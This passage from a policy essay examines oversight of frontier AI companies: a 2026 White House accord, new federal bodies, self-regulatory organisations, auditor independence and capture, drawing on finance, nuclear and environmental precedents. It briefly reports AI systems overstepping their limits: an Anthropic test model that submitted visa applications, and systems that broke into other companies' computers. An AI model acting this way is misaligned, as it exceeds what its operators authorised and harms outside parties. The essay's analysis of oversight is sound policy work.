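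The accord also leaves open what an auditor should test. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. An auditor could therefore truthfully confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if the company never designed them to catch the most serious dangers.

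The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The promises could have some legal effect even before that, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has often used this power when a company broke its own privacy policy. A developer that advertised independent audits but never commissioned any might face a similar case. This power covers only false claims, so a company could avoid it by promising little.

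### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put the Super Intelligence Force in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. He wrote that its task was "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect the interests of Americans and improve their lives. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its four leaders: Clayton, who is the chairman, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

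Several of these people have other interests in the outcome. Michael's department is a customer of the companies. In May 2026 it reached agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security. Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that helps fund the campaign against state AI laws. These facts don't show that either man puts promotion first, and Michael's department, as a customer, has good reasons to want systems that don't misbehave.

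The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that this began a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on the accord.

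The leaders had already told companies that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, so it remains unclear what the Force would do to a company that ignored the warning.

Michael's reporting system could reproduce one of the AEC's problems. Suppose a company reports a dangerous fault in a model that the armed forces already use. Publishing the report would warn other users but also embarrass the department that chose the model, and it might reveal a military weakness. If the same office decides both whether to keep using the model and what to tell the public, nobody outside that office can check how it weighed these interests.

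The Force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that David Sacks leads the council and that it will consult experts including Nobel laureates. Sacks had already said that calls for government approval of models were helping China catch up. The experts may well disagree with him, and their findings would carry more weight if published in their own words.

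Clayton openly defends combining promotion with oversight. In a CNBC interview on 30 September, he rejected a pause in AI development and compared the government's task to its past treatment of aviation. "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He added that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired, had promoted both capital formation and investor protection.

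Flying did become very safe while the industry grew, and passengers who trust aircraft buy more tickets. But Clayton leaves out that Congress changed the FAA's goals in 1996 because it no longer trusted one agency to both promote aviation and oversee its safety. American aviation also had mandatory certification and independent investigators who published the causes of crashes, neither of which the accord includes.

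The administration has acted against companies it promotes. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model before release at the government's request. Both companies called the interventions excessive. The interventions responded to security dangers, which also threaten American leadership, so they are weaker evidence of how the government would treat a fault that mainly harmed consumers.

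### Existing law and the Justice Department's task force

Clayton also argues that consumer-protection and product-liability law can already deal with harm from AI. The Force must review existing laws as part of its 120-day assessment. A clear official statement of which laws apply would help companies and victims even if it created no new duties.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, agrees that existing law already applies to the companies. In *Slippery slop*, she lists liability for defective products, negligence, deceptive business practices and criminal law. She wants prosecutors to use these laws immediately against executives whose systems have broken into other companies' computers. She also wants Congress to require testing of advanced systems and create independent supervision. Clayton sees existing law as a reason not to hurry with new rules, while Khan sees it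 as a minimum that the government has failed to enforce.

Enforcement depends heavily on the Justice Department, which has its own Super Intelligence Task Force. A memorandum of 13 October established the task force, and the department announced it on 5 November. According to the National Law Review, the task force will organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, recommend priorities, and write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct and judging companies' compliance measures. The guidance could give the accord some indirect force. Prosecutors often treat a company more leniently if it had a serious compliance programme, so they might ask whether it had kept its promises about auditors and internal controls.

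The memorandum also gives the task force a promotional role, which is to protect American leadership in AI and advise on proposals that "promote SI innovation without burdensome regulation". The task force absorbs an earlier one that the attorney general created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. Some of its lawyers may therefore investigate a developer for harming the public while their colleagues try to overturn the state law that the developer broke.

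The task force has asked other prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an AI case and before they bring charges or settle. The memorandum does not appear to require the task force's approval, but the National Law Review expects notification to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to plead their case. Central coordination can prevent contradictory prosecutions, but it also lets a few political appointees see every important case before it becomes public.

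### Dates set in December

The original accord had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026, members of the Force met the signatories to set some, with SpaceX now representing xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House statement. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the companies must also draft cybersecurity and biosecurity roadmaps.

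| Step | Date | Position after the December meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Signing of the accord | 29 September 2026 | Completed |
| Charter of the Super Intelligence Force | 15 October 2026 | Adopted |
| Justice Department task force | Announced 5 November 2026 | Created, with compliance guidance to follow |
| Internal safety teams and external auditors | 31 December 2026 | Promised |
| Announced process for internal controls | 31 December 2026 | Promised |
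| Cybersecurity and biosecurity roadmaps | 31 December 2026 | Promised |
| Minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 | Promised |
| First compliance reviews by board committees | 31 January 2027 | Companies "will aim to" hold them |
| End of the Force's 120-day period | About 12 February 2027 | Pending |

The completed steps all created documents or groups of officials, and the steps that would change how a company handles a dangerous model were still to come. The News International calls the new deadlines firm, but the White House wording on board committees is weaker, and its statement gives no consequence for missing a date. The order is also awkward, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due.

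Dates still make the accord easier to check. By February, journalists and legislators can ask each company who its auditor is and whether the board committee has met. They will find it harder to learn whether the auditor had full access to the most capable models, including those a company uses only internally.

At the same meeting, officials and AI companies responded to fears that the companies' recent discoveries had raised about the encryption protecting banks and private messages. They jointly repeated the government's view that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". That assessment may be correct, but when a government issues it together with the companies that made the discoveries, outsiders have more trouble telling whether it is an independent judgement or reflects a shared wish to calm the markets.

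### A self-regulatory organisation for AI

A self-regulatory organisation could make the companies' promises more uniform. This is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under state supervision. The usual American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (July 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a Finra-like AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan followed complaints from AI companies about improvised government interventions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a version in which independent technical experts would review models under federal supervision, and the industry would pay for the staff and computing power. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX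 praised his proposal. The administration had not decided which tests the body would use, who would fund it or what the SEC would do.

Such a body has advantages. Companies could pay salaries that a government cannot match, and their engineers know where the models are weak. The members could update a test within weeks of discovering a new danger, without waiting for Congress. A voluntary body can also start without a statute, as the accord did.

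But the more closely the body resembles FINRA, the more it needs a law. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and the SEC must approve most of its rules and can review its punishments. Without compulsory membership, an AI developer that disliked a finding could leave. Competitors that agreed to slow down together might also breach antitrust law. Khan notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for an exemption to allow this. She considers self-regulation a way to keep the government at a distance. She cites Meta, writing that its self-governance initiatives from around 2018 did not stop it from concealing evidence that its products harmed children and teenagers.

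The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* describes a bill that would move FINRA's powers to the SEC. The bill's sponsor, Lisa McClain, objects that investors have to use a private justice system run by the industry. But FINRA conducts thousands of examinations a year, funded largely by industry fees, while hundreds of employees left the SEC in 2025. Closing FINRA without funding a replacement would probably reduce supervision of brokers. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Graham Steele (2026) concludes that a self-regulatory body for AI can be one part of regulation but never all of it. He also worries that a badly designed system would lock in a few incumbents at the public's expense.

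In 2004 Clayton's old agency, the SEC, let large investment banks calculate their capital with their own models if their parent companies accepted its supervision, which no law required. Five banks joined. By late September 2008 Bear Stearns had needed a rescue, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself and the other two were becoming ordinary bank holding companies. SEC chairman Christopher Cox closed the programme and said the crisis had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". He thought the banks' option to leave had weakened the SEC's authority from the start. It was not the whole problem, since banks under compulsory supervision also failed that year.

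### Banks that measured their own risks

Finance also has good data on what happens when companies supply the measurements that determine how strictly they are regulated. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Capital is expensive, so banks generally prefer to hold less. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could follow standard capital requirements or, once supervisors had approved its models, base its requirements on its own estimates of each borrower's risk.

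Banks have a large incentive to report low risk. Under the Basel II formula for a typical corporate loan, a bank that reports a 2% annual chance of default needs about €9.2 million of capital for every €100 million it lends, but only about €7.4 million if it reports 1%.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the change using loan records from the German central bank. Banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, so the same bank had some loans under its own models while others were still under the standard rules. Many firms also borrowed from several banks. Behn and his colleagues could therefore compare loans to the same firm under different rules, which makes it less likely that differences came from the borrower or the economy rather than the regulation.

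"The Limits of Model-Based Regulation" found that banks systematically underreported risk when their own estimates determined their capital requirements. In an earlier version of the paper, actual default rates exceeded the banks' predictions by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the banks' own models had lower capital requirements but defaulted more often. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. Underreporting was worse at banks that had more to gain from it. Large banks, which could afford to build the models, expanded their lending at the expense of smaller ones.

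The financial crisis fell within the period and would have made many good-faith forecasts look too optimistic. But it hit loans under both systems, so it cannot easily explain why the problem was concentrated in loans whose reported risk affected capital requirements. It is less clear from the study how much of the problem came from deliberate manipulation, because a bank could also have built its model in good faith and then lent more to the kinds of borrowers whose risk the model happened to underestimate.

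An AI developer that tests its own models has a similar incentive once the results decide whether it can release them. It can choose easier tests or search less thoroughly for dangerous abilities. Some developers have published alarming results about their own models, and Anthropic restricted Mythos before any law required it. But banks also had less reason to skew their estimates before those estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. Developers' openness when testing is voluntary is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if a bad result automatically blocked a release.

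The problem would also be harder to detect in AI. Banks make thousands of loans, and within a few years the defaults show whether their predictions were too low. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes to check a developer's risk estimate against. Data on smaller incidents could partly substitute for one if companies had to report them and researchers could compare them with the companies' predictions.

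### When self-regulation has worked

Nuclear power is one of the better examples. After Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect each member's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees attributes much of its success to the risk that one more accident could have ruined the whole industry. The institute compared plants in front of all the chief executives, so the head of a badly run utility had to face his peers. It was also backed by a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the institute criticised the management for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's leaders left only after the shutdown and a further condemnation from the institute.

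The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, had weaker sanctions. American manufacturers adopted it after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Members did not improve faster, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox suggest that companies could join for the reputation without doing the work, because the programme had no outside verification and did not expel anyone.

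AI companies meet some of the conditions that helped the nuclear institute. There are few of them, and a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all. But the utilities mostly had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing their faults to one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one that discloses a weakness in its model may help a rival win them. They also lack a regulator like the NRC, with clear legal power to close an unsafe operation and a duty to explain why. The administration's export controls can have a similar effect, but companies cannot easily predict when officials will use them, and so have less reason to improve a particular safeguard.

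## Institutional designs meant to keep oversight independent

Overseers need independence from the companies they check and from politicians who want those companies to grow. A law can provide some of this independence by specifying who appoints the overseers, who pays them and who must act on their findings.

### Separating testers from regulators

When the UK government founded its AI institute, it wrote that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Separating testing from regulation protects the flow of information, because a company will be less open with the people testing its unfinished model if they can later fine it. Testers can also admit a mistake in their methods more easily if no legal decision depends on those methods.

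The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written with people from industry, academia and civil society, argues that Parliament should pass a law making the AI Safety Institute an independent technical body that develops tests and standards for regulators to use. The paper warns that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier British body, became less effective because it never received the independence it was promised. A statute would make it harder for a minister to redirect the AI Safety Institute in a speech, although the government would still set its budget.

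The evidence that separation keeps companies cooperative is mostly anecdotal. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praising the institute for moving as quickly as a start-up once it had access to a model. Such praise shows that the relationship works for the developer, but it is weaker evidence of whether the tests are strict enough.

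When authority is divided, the body that finds a danger may lack the power to stop it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, sees this gap in the United States, where the government's testing centre, CAISI, has no enforcement mandate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* draws a contrast with medicine, where regulators refuse to approve a cancer drug that doesn't work or whose benefits don't outweigh its costs. British spending also favoured testing over enforcement. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the government had set aside £400 million for the AI institute until the end of the decade, but only £10 million to prepare existing regulators for AI.

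Suppose testers find a serious fault four weeks before a model's release, and a regulator with few specialists needs eight weeks to check the evidence. The model would be on sale for a month before the regulator decided. A law could prevent this by automatically delaying the release for a short period after the testers' warning and requiring the regulator to decide within that period. But the testers would then have some regulatory power after all, and companies might become more guarded with them, so the law would probably also have to guarantee the testers access to models.

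Others would put research and regulation closer together. *Tony Blair Institute AI Safety Work*, a forum post, describes a different proposal from the same institute, for a national laboratory called Sentinel that would become the "brain" of a British and an international regulator. The rationale is that controlling AI remains a research problem, so a regulator that isn't doing the research will fall behind. Ritchie and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the existing institute stays separate but informs an independent regulator with enforcement powers. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, adds that a regulator could start by enforcing what companies have already promised, such as testing models before release.

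Events in 2026 showed that relying on goodwill is a weakness, since even a cooperative company may be unable to keep its promise if its own government objects. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models. By 12 October the British institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British regulator could respond to such a block by keeping untested models off the market, but Ritchie and colleagues caution that Britain's market is small enough for companies to leave.

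Britain has not yet taken that step. In August its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He announced further plans in October, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. He asked companies to work with the institute but did not require them to.

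### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Private auditors can add capacity that a government lacks, but an auditor whose client can dismiss it has a reason to be lenient. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to submit environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy there and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

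Working with the state regulator, the researchers selected 473 plants and randomly placed about half under different rules for two years. Each plant in this group was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more accurately under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

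Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in pollution readings. The heaviest polluters made most of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

The experiment is unusually good evidence because chance decided which plants got the new rules. But it changed several things at once, so it cannot show how well random assignment would work without the central pool or the repeat measurements. An AI law that copied only the cheapest part might achieve much less.

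AI models are also harder to audit than factory emissions. In Gujarat, engineers could measure a plant's smoke again and compare the result with a legal limit. Most AI dangers have no agreed limit, and a second auditor may get a different result by asking the model different questions. Gujarat also had many auditors, while few organisations can test a frontier model, and some of those already work for its developer. Finally, the plants faced a regulator that could punish them, and an honest AI audit might change little if no one could act on it.

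A government could still adapt much of the design. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign auditors from a list after removing those with conflicts of interest. A second team could repeat some tests on the same version of the model. The White House Accord includes none of these measures, since it lets each company hire its own auditor.

Two California bills from 2025 focused on approving auditors. In its original form, SB 813 let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would gain a legal defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report misconduct by auditors.

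Approval can keep out obvious frauds, and the power to withdraw it gives auditors something to lose. Enrolment is a weaker check than designation because being on a list does not show that an auditor is competent. Neither bill included random assignment of auditors or payment from a common fund, both of which were central to the Gujarat experiment. A developer seeking certification under SB 813 could choose the most lenient approved body. Because the legal defence would give companies a commercial reason to support such a law, their support would be poor evidence that the certification was strict.

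### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who visits once a year may see only what a company has prepared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could examine models that a company uses only internally and notice when staff cut a test short.

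Mehta's measure of testing multiplies the hours an evaluator spends by a weight for independence and a weight for access. As an illustration, he gives full access to a model's internal workings a weight of 1 and use of its public interface a weight of 0.2. A fully independent team that spent 500 hours on the public interface would therefore get credit for 100 hours. Company staff with an independence weight of 0.3 who spent 1,000 hours with full access would get credit for 300. Giving the outside team full access would raise its credit to 500. The weights are rough guesses, but they show why a company could admit many evaluators and still learn little from them if it restricted what they could see.

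Evaluators who work in a company every day may also start to share its outlook. Some evidence for this comes from banking. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision of large banks, which included teams stationed at the banks. The staff he interviewed described excessive deference to the banks and a reluctance to speak up. The interviews took place after a financial crisis, when people had reason to look for such a failure, but many of the staff gave similar accounts.

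Rotating inspectors offers some protection against capture. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and generally moves them within seven years. A much shorter term might make sense for AI evaluators because AI changes so quickly, although each new evaluator would need time to learn the company's systems.

A company that pays its evaluators under a voluntary pledge can also end the arrangement. Evaluators would be more independent if someone else paid them, if they could report a serious danger to the government without the company's permission, and if the company had to explain publicly why it had removed an evaluator.

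### Paying private regulators to be vigilant

Some researchers would go beyond auditing and let private regulators compete. In 2019, Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a "regulatory market", in which a government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and AI companies must hire one of them. Competition should encourage regulators to invent better tests, but it could also encourage them to please the companies that hire them.

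*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race model by Han and colleagues to study how the government should pay these regulators. Each regulator chooses between good and poor vetting. Good vetting costs 1 unit more and detects unsafe conduct 60% of the time, while poor vetting never detects it. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding whether to behave safely. In the cases of most interest, they do so only under a good regulator.

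Paying every regulator a flat fee fails because a poor regulator earns the same fee without the cost of good oversight. Rewarding regulators whose companies have no recorded violations also fails, since a regulator that never looks for violations will never record one.

Paying regulators only for the violations they catch also fails. Companies behave safely when they see that a regulator is good, so the regulator has nothing to catch and earns no bounty. The regulator then stops paying for good vetting, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies, which overlooked new risks before the financial crisis of 2007–8.

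They recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays every regulator but takes the money back if it discovers unsafe conduct that the regulator missed. The table uses their example payment of 1.2 units.

| Payment rule | Profit from good vetting | Profit from poor vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty for each violation caught | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | 0.2 | 0 |

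Only the vigilant incentive makes good vetting more profitable. It pays regulators for deterring unsafe conduct, even when there is none left to find. In simulations, however, some regulators still become complacent, and unsafe conduct returns for a time. If companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, a payment of 1.2 is too small to make good vetting worthwhile. A larger payment would help, but it would also make regulators stricter where the risk was low and caution did more harm than good.

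The model assumes that the government always finds out what a poor regulator missed, although a government able to do that would have less need of private regulators. Suppose instead that it finds out with probability q. With a payment of g, a good regulator earns g − 1, while a poor one expects to keep g(1 − q). Good vetting is then more profitable only if:

g > 1/q

If the government discovers a quarter of the failures, it must pay more than 4 units for work that costs 1. It could instead keep the payment at 1.2 and add a fine of more than 2.8 units for each failure it discovers. Either way, the government needs public investigators who can sometimes catch what a private regulator missed, much as Gujarat needed engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements.

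The model also has 50 AI companies and 50 regulators learning by imitation. But frontier AI has only a handful of companies, so one large customer could provide most of a regulator's income. Keeping that customer might matter more to the regulator than the government's payment. Random assignment would reduce this problem, but it would also remove some of the competition that regulatory markets are supposed to provide.

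### Oversight inside a state AGI project

Oversight is harder still when the state builds the AI. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for a US government AGI project, starting with its purpose. The project should keep assessing how difficult it is to make advanced AI behave as intended, preserve the option of stopping, and plan from the start for what happens if it succeeds. These priorities address the danger that a project will continue because its founders defined success as finishing first.

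The main institution in her proposal is a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give it the power to approve or forbid the training of larger models and important internal uses of them. Decisions that might be irreversible would require more than a simple majority. The board could judge whether a step was technically safe, but elected officials would keep control of diplomacy and strategy.

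The AGI board's members could be appointed like those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department must respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AGI board's decisions to be binding. She contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where a panel of four physicists could only advise the committee that considered the use of the bomb.

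Several other features separate people who might otherwise have to judge their own work:

- A risk monitoring team estimates the danger at each major stage but does not manage the project. A 1983 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, supported distinguishing between these tasks. It stopped short of recommending separate staff, because they might communicate less.
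- An internal audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, checks whether the project follows its own rules and whether those rules work.
- A separate intelligence office tracks foreign projects, so that the people building AGI cannot exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.
- Staff can dissent through a representative who keeps their names secret, and a panel has to resolve the dispute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar procedure for technical disagreements.

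Hastings-Woodhouse would also let junior staff stop work briefly if they saw an urgent danger, though longer pauses would need more senior approval. Toyota gives its production workers a comparable power. A false alarm at a car factory reduces output somewhat, but in an AGI race it might also seem to help an adversary, and managers could pressure staff not to use the power. Hastings-Woodhouse also acknowledges a risk of sabotage, which requiring senior approval for longer pauses would limit.

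The proposal draws on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Interviews are a sensible way to collect ideas about an institution that doesn't exist, since nobody can measure its performance. But the paper does not state how many experts it consulted, how it chose them or what it asked, so readers cannot tell whether a feature had wide support. Wei and colleagues did publish such counts for their interviews.

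Even unanimous experts could be wrong, because none of them has run an AGI project and people who know one another's work may share mistaken assumptions. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk, and those who had were likely to perceive the risk differently. Choosing a board for its knowledge of catastrophic risk may be right, but it also partly selects for members' views of the danger, which might differ from those of the wider field.

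The precedents from nuclear power, aviation and manufacturing are evidence that individual features are workable, but they do not show that the features would survive together in a secret project under a president impatient for results. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that current science could not produce the safety evidence her board would demand for very advanced models, so obeying the rules would delay AGI. A government that had founded the project to win a race would have to accept the delay, replace the board's members or ask Congress to weaken the board's powers.

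### Safeguards against capture

Private meetings and job offers can erode formal independence. Wei and colleagues recommend stronger rules on transparency and ethics, more technical expertise in government and civil society, and independent sources of funding. Some of these measures have been tried in other industries.

Disclosing officials' contacts with outside groups makes unequal access visible. After the financial crisis, American agencies published records of their meetings about the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit. Using these records, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec found in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013) that financial companies and their representatives took part in about nine out of ten meetings held before the agencies proposed the rule. A researcher who had only the thousands of public comments, mostly from ordinary citizens, might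 have concluded that citizens had more of the officials' attention than the industry did.

Lobbying disclosure rules don't equalise access, and lobbyists can move their conversations to places the rules don't cover. An AI agency would learn and reveal more by publishing companies' proposed wording as well as meeting dates. It could delay publishing security details without hiding that a meeting took place.

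Limits on moving between an agency and a company are meant to keep officials from favouring a future employer. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents appeared to be of lower quality. A waiting period before AI testers could join a company whose models they had tested would weaken this incentive.

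But future jobs can also reward toughness. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later left for law firms that defend clients against the SEC had, on average, pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. Patent examiners show a different pattern because they can please a future employer by granting its patents, while a lawyer can impress one by winning cases. AI evaluators could face either incentive, depending on whether companies want to hire people who find faults or people who overlook them.

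A long ban would also make recruitment harder. Government institutes need people who have built frontier models, and many would refuse a job that kept them out of the industry for five years afterwards. Mehta instead suggests letting company staff serve on expert groups for limited periods but excluding them from matters that involve their employer. For permanent officials, a one-year ban on joining a company they had personally assessed would deter fewer candidates than a ban on the whole industry. Paying them during that year would make the ban fairer.

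Public funding of expertise reduces an agency's dependence on companies for both knowledge and money. Charging the industry instead has a mixed record in medicine. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help the US Food and Drug Administration hire reviewers, and in exchange the agency has accepted targets for how quickly it decides. Reviews became faster, but in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the analysis. If the finding is right, the deadlines may have done more harm than the fees by pressuring reviewers to finish.

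An AI agency could charge companies without letting them negotiate its deadlines or withhold payment after an unwelcome finding. A compulsory levy that the legislature sets for several years would protect the agency's independence better than a fee for each approval. Public funding can also threaten that independence, because a government that wants faster growth can cut the budget of an agency that stands in the way. Funding universities and independent testers would keep some expertise outside the government's control.

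Review dates address rules that have become outdated or that incumbents have learned to exploit. Mehta proposes reviewing companies' reporting requirements at least once a year, with a faster procedure for new dangers. Legislators can go further and make a law expire unless they renew it, but renewal easily becomes routine. The US Congress repeatedly renewed the Patriot Act power that the government used to collect telephone records in bulk. It curbed the practice in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. The expiry date created an occasion for reform, but legislators and the public also needed to know how the government was using the power.

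An expiry date can also help the industry. Companies that could not get an AI safety law repealed would only have to block its renewal, and Callander's argument implies that they may be more powerful by then. A law that came up for renewal every five years, with an 80% chance of passing each time, would have only a 51% chance of surviving three votes. A legislature could instead require an independent review every few years and a public vote on its recommendations, with the existing rule staying in force until legislators changed it. Automatic expiry suits emergency powers better, because a government that wants to keep them should have to show that the emergency continues.
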